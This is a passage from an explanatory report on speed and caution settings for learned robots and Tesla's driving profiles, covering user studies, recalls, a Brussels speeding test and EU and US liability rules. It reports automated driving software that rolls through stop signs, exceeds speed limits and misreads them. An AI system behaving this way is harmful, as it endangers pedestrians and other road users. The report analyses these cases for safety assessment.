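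A slider is therefore unsuitable as an emergency control, and the robot still needs a stop button that bypasses the policy. A developer could shorten the delay by sending any reduction in speed straight to the low-level controller as well as to the policy. The arm would slow down sooner, though it might fail the task because the policy hadn't planned for the change.

### What people do when they control the speed

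Experiments with conventional robots give some evidence of how people use speed controls. These robots followed movements that engineers had programmed or planned, so participants didn't have to judge when a higher speed would make a learned policy fail.

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) describes an experiment at Ruhr University Bochum in which 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. One group worked with a robot at a fixed 65% of its top speed, which was 500 mm per second. A second group had buttons for 30%, 65% and 100%. For a third group, the robot slowed automatically as a person's head or hands came closer, and stopped at 25 cm.

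| Speed control | People | Task demands | Absorption in the work | Time per gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 1.70 | 4.68 | 446 s |
| Buttons | 11 | 2.52 | 6.91 | 381 s |
| Automatic | 6 | 1.83 | 8.46 | 320 s |

The middle columns are average questionnaire scores, and higher numbers mean more demanding or more absorbing work. People with buttons felt they had more say over their work than the fixed-speed group, but they also found the work more demanding. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to change the speed interrupts the task. The added demand may be temporary, because the button group's score for demands fell from 3.09 on the first gearbox to 1.73 on the fourth.

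The times don't show that either kind of control makes people more productive, because the fixed robot was limited to 65% of full speed while the others could reach 100%. The researchers also didn't record errors, so gearboxes finished faster might have been built worse. The automatic group had only six members, so its apparent advantages need to be tested with more people.

The automatic group also tended to report having more say over their work than the fixed-speed group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people could control the robot indirectly by moving closer or farther away, which would give them some control without a button.

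### Do people prefer a robot that slows down near them?

In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 16 people build small Lego models beside a robot arm and hand them over. In one condition, the arm always worked at the highest speed suitable for the task. In the other, it slowed to 80%, 50% or 30% of that speed as the person came closer, and at very short distances it changed its path to avoid them.

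Participants rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire, averaging 8.36 with the adaptive arm and 9.65 with the fixed one. Fifteen of the 16 preferred the adaptive arm, and many said they felt more comfortable or safer. Three said they trusted it more.

The adaptive arm averaged only 67% of the fixed arm's speed. Hostettler and colleagues didn't test an arm that always ran at 67%, so the benefit could come from the lower speed rather than the adaptation. They had also explained the adaptive behaviour to participants beforehand, which may have shaped their answers. Five participants said they hadn't consciously noticed the adaptation while building.

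Other experiments also suggest that speed affects people, though not always in the same way:

- In *relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with a two-armed ABB robot at a low and a high speed. At the high speed, they believed they could be more productive but reported a higher workload.
- Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, had 56 people work with a virtual arm. They varied its size, speed and freedom of movement, and speed stood out in its effect on people's ratings.
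- *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) reports a test with 111 people of a robot that either sped up or slowed down while avoiding them, at a short or a long distance. Neither choice affected their workload.

The 111 participants rated the robot as more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down. The researchers tested ten scales, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results for hesitancy and weakness are strong enough to make that unlikely. The difference in hesitancy was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. An operator who slows a robot down to reassure someone may therefore make it look hesitant.

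### Do users drift towards faster settings?

The Bochum experiment gives a small sign of such a drift. Most people who had buttons to change the robot's speed soon raised it from 65% to 100%, and they reported feeling about as safe as the group whose robot stayed at 65%. They changed the speed about once on average, so they mostly picked a setting and kept it.

This choice was reasonable for a robot whose top speed was capped for work near people. With a learned policy, the same habit could lead the user to a setting where the robot often fails. If failures are rare, users may be slow to drop the habit. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs at normal speed and 3% at a faster setting. About 54% of users (0.97²⁰) would see no failures in their first 20 fast runs and would notice only the time saved.

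People can also over-rely on a safeguard, trusting it so much that they take less care themselves. One participant in Hostettler and colleagues' study said that the adaptive robot felt safer and that they "had no problem with keeping smaller distances". This is only one remark, but it shows how a safeguard could lead people to give up some of the distance that protects them.

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* cites work by Kidwell and colleagues, who argued that letting people who supervise automated systems choose how much of the work to automate can make them less complacent and more attentive, but can also increase their workload. Choosing a robot's speed is a smaller decision, so it may not have the same benefit. Cars with selectable driving styles are a closer comparison, because they also let a user trade caution for speed.

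### When the operator and a bystander disagree

The person who sets a robot's speed may not be the one at risk. A hospital worker may want a robot to finish quickly while the patient beside it wants it to be careful. The experiments above collected people's reports of their own comfort but didn't test what happens when two people want the same robot to behave differently.

In interviews by Hostettler and colleagues, three of the people who preferred the slower, adaptive robot said they would probably choose the fixed one if they had to meet a high performance target. An employer who sets such a target could therefore push workers towards a faster setting without touching the slider. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people beside a faster arm felt they had to speed up to match it. An operator who raises the speed may therefore put pressure on a colleague to work faster too.

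When an operator and a patient want different speeds, it would be better to let anyone within the robot's reach lower the maximum speed, and let the operator choose any setting below it, than to average the two wishes. The operator would usually lose some time, but the other person would avoid a risk they hadn't agreed to. If the operator wanted 1.5× and the patient wanted 0.5×, averaging would set the robot to 1×, twice the speed the patient wanted.

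This rule could let one nervous visitor hold up a whole ward, and a delay can harm a patient who is waiting for medicine. The lower limit should therefore end when the person leaves the robot's reach, and urgent tasks would need rules that everyone has agreed on beforehand.

How much say a person should have also depends on how the robot's work affects them. A passer-by has a strong claim to decide how fast and how close the robot may come, but little claim to decide how it stacks boxes. A patient whom the robot is feeding or dressing has a claim over the whole task, because it involves their body. The patient's wishes should normally count for more than the operator's wish to finish quickly.

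The operator also can't assume that the other person wants the slowest setting. Oechsner and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot passed people at speeds from 35 to 170 cm per second. People preferred the slowest speed only when the robot came closest. At the other distances they were most comfortable at 80 cm per second, partly because at the slowest speed the robot kept them waiting.

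Bystanders often can't reach the slider or don't know that it exists. A robot that slows down when someone approaches gives them some influence, but it responds to their position rather than their wishes. A patient in bed can't step back, and a small child may not understand why the robot has slowed down. Patients who can use a button could have their own to lower the robot's maximum speed. This would be more reliable than asking it to work "carefully", a request that Lee and colleagues' program often missed.

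## Who is responsible when a user picks a riskier setting?

The user is usually responsible for choosing the setting and supervising the robot, while the manufacturer is responsible for offering the setting and for what the robot does at that setting.

Far more people have used a caution setting in a car than on a robot arm. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The driver can choose a profile, from very cautious to aggressive, and change it while driving. Since 2024 the system has relied mainly on a neural network trained on recordings of people driving, so it resembles a robot's learned policy. Tesla has published little about how a profile changes the network's output.

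### The 2022 recall over rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of drivers an update that let their cars roll slowly through some stop signs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for this. First, the function had to be switched on in the "FSD Beta Profile settings". The car also had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with good visibility, no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the intersection. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

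NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the function and to disable it with another software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

News reports disagree about which profiles allowed rolling stops, and the recall report doesn't name any. Insurance Journal (2022) says drivers opted into them by choosing "Assertive". According to The Drive, "Average" allowed them too. The discrepancy affects how much the drivers had agreed to, because someone who picks "Assertive" might expect the car to bend a rule, but someone who picks "Average" probably wouldn't.

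A manufacturer can't escape responsibility for illegal behaviour by making it optional. State laws require a complete stop, and Tesla had to remove its rolling-stop function even though each driver had a way to avoid it.

The remedy was simple because the rolling stop was a separate function with written conditions. CarExpert notes that "Assertive" also made the car follow more closely and change lanes more often, and the recall did not change those behaviors. If a network has learned to drive too fast from its training data, there may be no single function to switch off. The developer then has to retrain the network or add a speed cap outside it.

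### "Mad Max" and the driver's responsibility

In October 2025, Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max. According to release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode's killer feature*, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next profile down. Tesla also reposted a social media message that recommended the profile to anyone running late.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information after social media reports that cars in the "Mad Max" profile could exceed speed limits. The agency said the driver is "fully responsible" for controlling the car and following the rules of the road (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*).

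That statement concerns the driver's duty to obey traffic law. Tesla still has its own duty to sell cars without safety defects, which NHTSA was already enforcing. On 7 October 2025, the agency had opened an investigation into about 2.88 million cars, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and crashed.

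None of those 58 reports is evidence against Mad Max, because the investigation opened before Tesla released the profile. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), in which it said the investigation would assess how well FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February.

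In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges speeding in active school zones and covers roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, nobody could blame a driver's choice of profile, because the automated system was driving.

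### From a top speed to five profiles

Before version 14 of FSD, drivers could set both a driving style and a maximum speed. Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* describes how drivers set the maximum on highways as a percentage above the posted limit. The system picked its own speed up to that maximum. The driver could lower the maximum at once with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, for example in a school zone.

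Version 14, which Tesla released in October 2025, removed this control. Drivers now choose from five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy*, each profile sets both the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. A driver who wants quick lane changes but strict obedience to speed limits can no longer choose that combination.

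The menu still contains a speed offset, but it only controls a warning. In *Less control on FSD v14*, an owners' forum discussion, Djinndjinn describes setting it to zero to try to slow the car. The car stayed at the same speed and chimed continuously.

### When a profile changes its meaning

Owners also complain that the same profile behaves differently after an update. In November 2025, a Teslarati reviewer found that version 14.2.1 seemed to limit Hurry to 10 mph above the speed limit on highways. The gap between profiles had grown so wide that switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. Teslarati reported that the next update changed the behaviour again.

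Other complaints conflict. Some owners found Standard too fast, while in January 2026 the same outlet posted an example of Mad Max driving at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone after the traffic ahead had pulled away. These are drivers' impressions of single trips, and a misread sign or a bend in the road could explain some of them. Nobody seems to have published speeds for the same route driven in the same profile before and after an update.

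Even so, the complaints show a problem with named settings, since an update can change what a setting does without changing its name. Suppose a driver learns in November that Hurry stays within 10 mph of the limit, and a December update removes that restriction. The driver now runs a greater risk without having changed any settings. It's hard to argue that the driver chose this risk unless Tesla explained the change and the driver had a chance to pick another profile.

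### Should Tesla restore the number?

On 3 August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, rejected owners' requests to bring back the maximum speed. He called it "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that causes more problems than it solves. He said Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead.

Elluswamy didn't give detailed reasons in the short post, but there are some good ones. The right speed depends on traffic, weather and the road, and a driver who sets a maximum for the highway may forget to change it in town. A fixed maximum can also hold up other cars, as the Teslarati reviewer complained when Hurry seemed to go no faster than 10 mph over the limit. Five profiles are also easier to test than five profiles combined with every possible maximum.

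The owners' best reply is that the old speed setting was only a maximum, so the car could always go slower for rain or a bend. Drivers set that one firm limit, and the network decided everything else. Drivers also pay the fines, and one owner quoted by Teslarati argued that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it won't let drivers set the speed.

Responsibility would be even harder to settle if the system inferred preferences from users' behavior. For example, if a driver often presses the accelerator because the car hesitates at junctions, the system might learn to drive faster everywhere, though no one ever chose that. A second driver who borrowed the car might also get the driving style it learned from the first.

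An optional maximum speed would meet most of the owners' objections, and Tesla could still keep the profiles. Drivers who trust the system could leave the limit off. Tesla would have to test that the car responds safely when the limit takes effect, but it sold cars with such a control for years.

### Two speeding tickets

Two tickets from 2026 show that police hold the driver responsible, but not that a riskier profile caused the speeding.

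Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car news site Electrek, received a speeding ticket in Quebec. In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket*, he writes that his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone less than two minutes after he turned on Full Self-Driving (FSD). He says he was using Standard, the middle profile. He also says his video shows that FSD was active and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator, but Tesla's camera recording doesn't include the profile.

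Lambert accepts that he was responsible and doesn't want Tesla to pay. He complains that with the old control he would have set the car to at most 15 km/h over the limit, or about 65 km/h. That would still have been illegal, but he thinks an officer would probably have ignored it. Removing the numeric setting therefore took away his control over how far he broke the law. The old control would also have let a driver who wanted to obey the law set the offset to zero.

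TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports a second case, from Parker, Colorado, where police stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the car, and the police replied that "driver assistance technology does not replace the driver". The profile the driver had chosen is unknown, so this case can't support any claim about profiles.

### Which profile did the Brussels test use?

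The Brussels test also used Standard. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), the car ran version 14.2.2.6 with the speed offset at zero. The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, and Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* sets 20 km/h for residential zones where people share the street with cars.

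| Type of street | Stretches tested | Stretches where the car exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zone | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| 20 km/h residential zone | 12 | 5 (42%) |

The car's top speeds on the 16 faster stretches averaged 44 km/h. Some news reports give this as the car's average speed, which makes the speeding sound more constant than it was. But johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

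On about 90% of the stretches, the car showed the driver a limit that was too high. It sometimes displayed the 30 km/h sign correctly, then went back to 50. It also tried several times to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. Johanna.be found that the car was otherwise careful and polite around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way early.

These results don't show what the Standard profile contributed to the speeding, because the group tested no other profile, and a car whose software applies a limit of 50 km/h might drive at 44 km/h in several profiles. The wrong limit is a more likely cause of much of the speeding than the driver's choice of profile. The test also covered only one car and one software version, on streets the group had selected. But it shows that a driver can pick the middle setting, leave the offset at zero and still end up well over the limit.

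Wrong speed limits are a problem in Australia too. During 100 days of driving with FSD there, a researcher writing for the University of Queensland (2026) had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools.

### How European authorities responded

Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved Tesla's FSD in Belgium, said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to correct the system's errors. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) also reports that RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system in Europe, would consider the safety group's findings in its monitoring.

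The ministry's position is difficult to apply when the car displays wrong information. Drivers can still read road signs and have a duty to do so, but a driver who misses a sign and then glances at the screen gets false reassurance from the product they are meant to supervise.

Tesla's own evidence is more favourable. EVwire reports that FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 98% of 708 samples. Both sets of results can be correct, because traffic in a 30 km/h zone often exceeds the limit, so a car can keep pace with other drivers and still break the law. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, acknowledges that drivers may choose to use FSD on only some kinds of trips, which can distort comparisons with manual driving.

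Some authorities wanted more than a supervising driver. According to newmobility.news, Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to reject Tesla's system unless the company disabled the feature that lets it exceed posted speed limits. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that France had also raised the issue of speeding.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Germany negotiated a cap of 10% over the speed limit, while the version approved in the Netherlands allows the car to go up to 50% over the detected limit. Tesla also renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe because the German transport ministry considered the old name misleading.

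Such a cap works only if the car detects the speed limit correctly. The table shows the highest speed each rule would allow on a street where the true limit is 30 km/h.

| Limit the car detects | Highest speed at 10% over | Highest speed at 50% over |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (correct) | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h (wrong) | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |

The German rule would make a large difference when the car reads the sign correctly. But if the car applies a 50 km/h limit by mistake, even the stricter rule would allow 55 km/h, which is faster than the average top speed in the Brussels test.

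### What recorded data can settle

Recorded data can clear a manufacturer as well as incriminate it. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver blamed the car's software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. Without the pedal data, investigators would have had to weigh the driver's account against Tesla's.

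Records help only if someone outside the company can read them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla blacked out the explanations in the published crash reports, and the Dutch approval file is also closed to the public. A company may have a fair reason to protect technical secrets, but bereaved families and other drivers then have to rely on regulators to judge the explanations.

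### EU rules for robots as machines

Robots come under different laws from cars. In the EU, the main law for industrial robots is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Some household appliances fall under separate rules for electrical, radio and general consumer products, so the maker of a home robot first has to work out which laws apply.

The Machinery Regulation and the ISO standard for industrial robots both cover foreseeable misuse, meaning use that departs from the instructions but results from predictable human behaviour. But if the instructions allow the user to set a slider to its maximum, doing so counts as normal use, and the manufacturer has to make that setting safe.

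Several of its requirements for control systems bear directly on speed and caution settings:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- A machine that can change its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and the space in which it may move.
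- It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.
- If different operating modes need different protective measures, the machine needs a lockable mode selector or restricted access, much as under the ISO standard.

A speed slider can satisfy these rules if it works below a limit that the user can't change. A slider that also raises the limit, or switches off a sensor that detects people, would be much harder to defend.

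The regulation also requires records, but mainly about safety software. For five years after each upload, the manufacturer must make it possible to trace which versions of that software were loaded onto the machine. For some machines with learned safety functions, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for a year. If a robot's learned policy is separate from its safety system, these rules may not require any record of the user's slider setting.

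### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires designers to help people resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A slider alone would not meet these requirements, because slowing a robot down isn't the same as overriding or stopping it.

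High-risk systems must log events automatically. An organisation that uses one has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to suitably trained people, and generally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital would have these duties, rather than the nurse who moves the slider.

These rules would not cover every learned robot. An AI system built into a machine counts as high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it and it is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A policy that only folds laundry might not count as high-risk if an independent system limits its speed and force. Separating the policy from the system that limits it makes the robot safer and easier to certify, but could also mean nobody has to log the policy's settings.

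EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for other high-risk uses, such as hiring, start on 2 December 2027. The agreement also aimed to spare machinery makers overlapping requirements under two laws, so the Machinery Regulation may matter more for many robots.

### Who pays when someone is hurt?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm.

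Courts judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account how it could reasonably be expected to be used. If a robot's "fast" setting makes it swing its arm through a space where patients sit, the manufacturer could hardly argue that users could not reasonably be expected to choose that setting.

A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control. This would include an update that made the "Standard" setting more dangerous. The manufacturer can be liable too if it fails to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

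Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation to a user who recklessly picks the fastest setting and gets hurt. But if a defect and the user's recklessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer still owes the bystander full compensation. It can then try to recover part of the money from the user under national law.

Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep good logs, which may be their best proof that the robot behaved as its setting specified.

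### The US position

The US has no federal equivalent of these EU laws for robots. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but the federal workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots. It can consult industry standards, including the US version of the ISO standard for industrial robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous home robots after they go on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect.

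State law decides most claims for compensation. In many states, a jury can divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did this in a case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, an older Tesla system. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned him two thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one third, and Tesla contested the verdict.

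That case didn't involve a choice of profile, and one jury's decision doesn't bind another. But the case shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver made an obvious mistake. The same reasoning could apply when a user pushes a robot's slider to its maximum, if the manufacturer could have limited the slider's range cheaply.

### What should an assessor ask for?

An assessor, such as a safety inspector or a hospital's purchasing team, should start with the range of settings the manufacturer has tested. For each setting, the manufacturer should state which tasks and loads it tested, how many trials it ran and how often the robot failed. An average across all settings could hide one that fails, and the dip in the middle of Jia and Chen's drawer results shows why testing only the two ends isn't enough. The slider shouldn't reach any setting that has no test results. If a robot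 has separate speed and caution settings, the assessor should also ask for test results on combinations of the two.

Access levels should reflect who bears the risk. Anyone near the robot should be able to slow it down, but only trained staff should be able to raise its maximum speed. Only the manufacturer or a qualified engineer should be able to change the safety system's limits. An assessor can check this in a few minutes by trying to exceed the limit without a code. The assessor should also restart the robot to see whether it returns to a safe default or to the last user's setting.

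Lambert's video shows why the robot needs a **log of settings**. It records what the car did, but not which profile he had chosen. A useful log entry for a robot arm might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of change | 14:03:22 |
| Who made it | Nurse, with the slider |
| Commanded speed | From 1× to 1.5× |
| Speed allowed after limits | 1.25× |
| Fastest hand movement in the next 10 seconds | 0.6 m/s |
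| Task | Bringing a cup to a bed |
| Software version | 4.2.1 |

The difference between the third and fourth rows matters because the nurse asked for more speed than the robot delivered. If a scheduler changes the setting, the log should name both the scheduler and the person who turned it on. An employer could misuse the log to check how hard people work, so staff should know what it contains, who may read it and when the employer deletes it. Injured people need a way to get the relevant part of the log without depending on the manufacturer's goodwill.

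An assessor should also ask what happens after an update, because even an improvement can change how the robot behaves at a given setting. Suppose a robot has a realised speed of 1.4× when the user asks for 2×, and a better low-level controller raises this to 1.8×. The robot now works 29% faster, even though the user has left the slider at 2×. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer should repeat a fixed set of tests at every setting and publish the old and new speeds and failure rates. If a setting becomes noticeably faster or riskier, the robot should switch to a slower one until the user accepts the change. The buyer should also be able to postpone an update that isn't needed for safety, or go back to the previous version.

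Finally, the robot should **display its actual speed** next to the commanded one. For a robot arm, this is the speed of the hand in metres per second. The display should also show which limit is in force and why, for example that the robot has slowed because someone is within a metre. In the Brussels test, the driver had to compare the speedometer reading with a displayed limit that was often wrong. An assessor should therefore check the displayed limit against an independent measurement, as the Belgian testers did when they compared the car's screen with the street signs.
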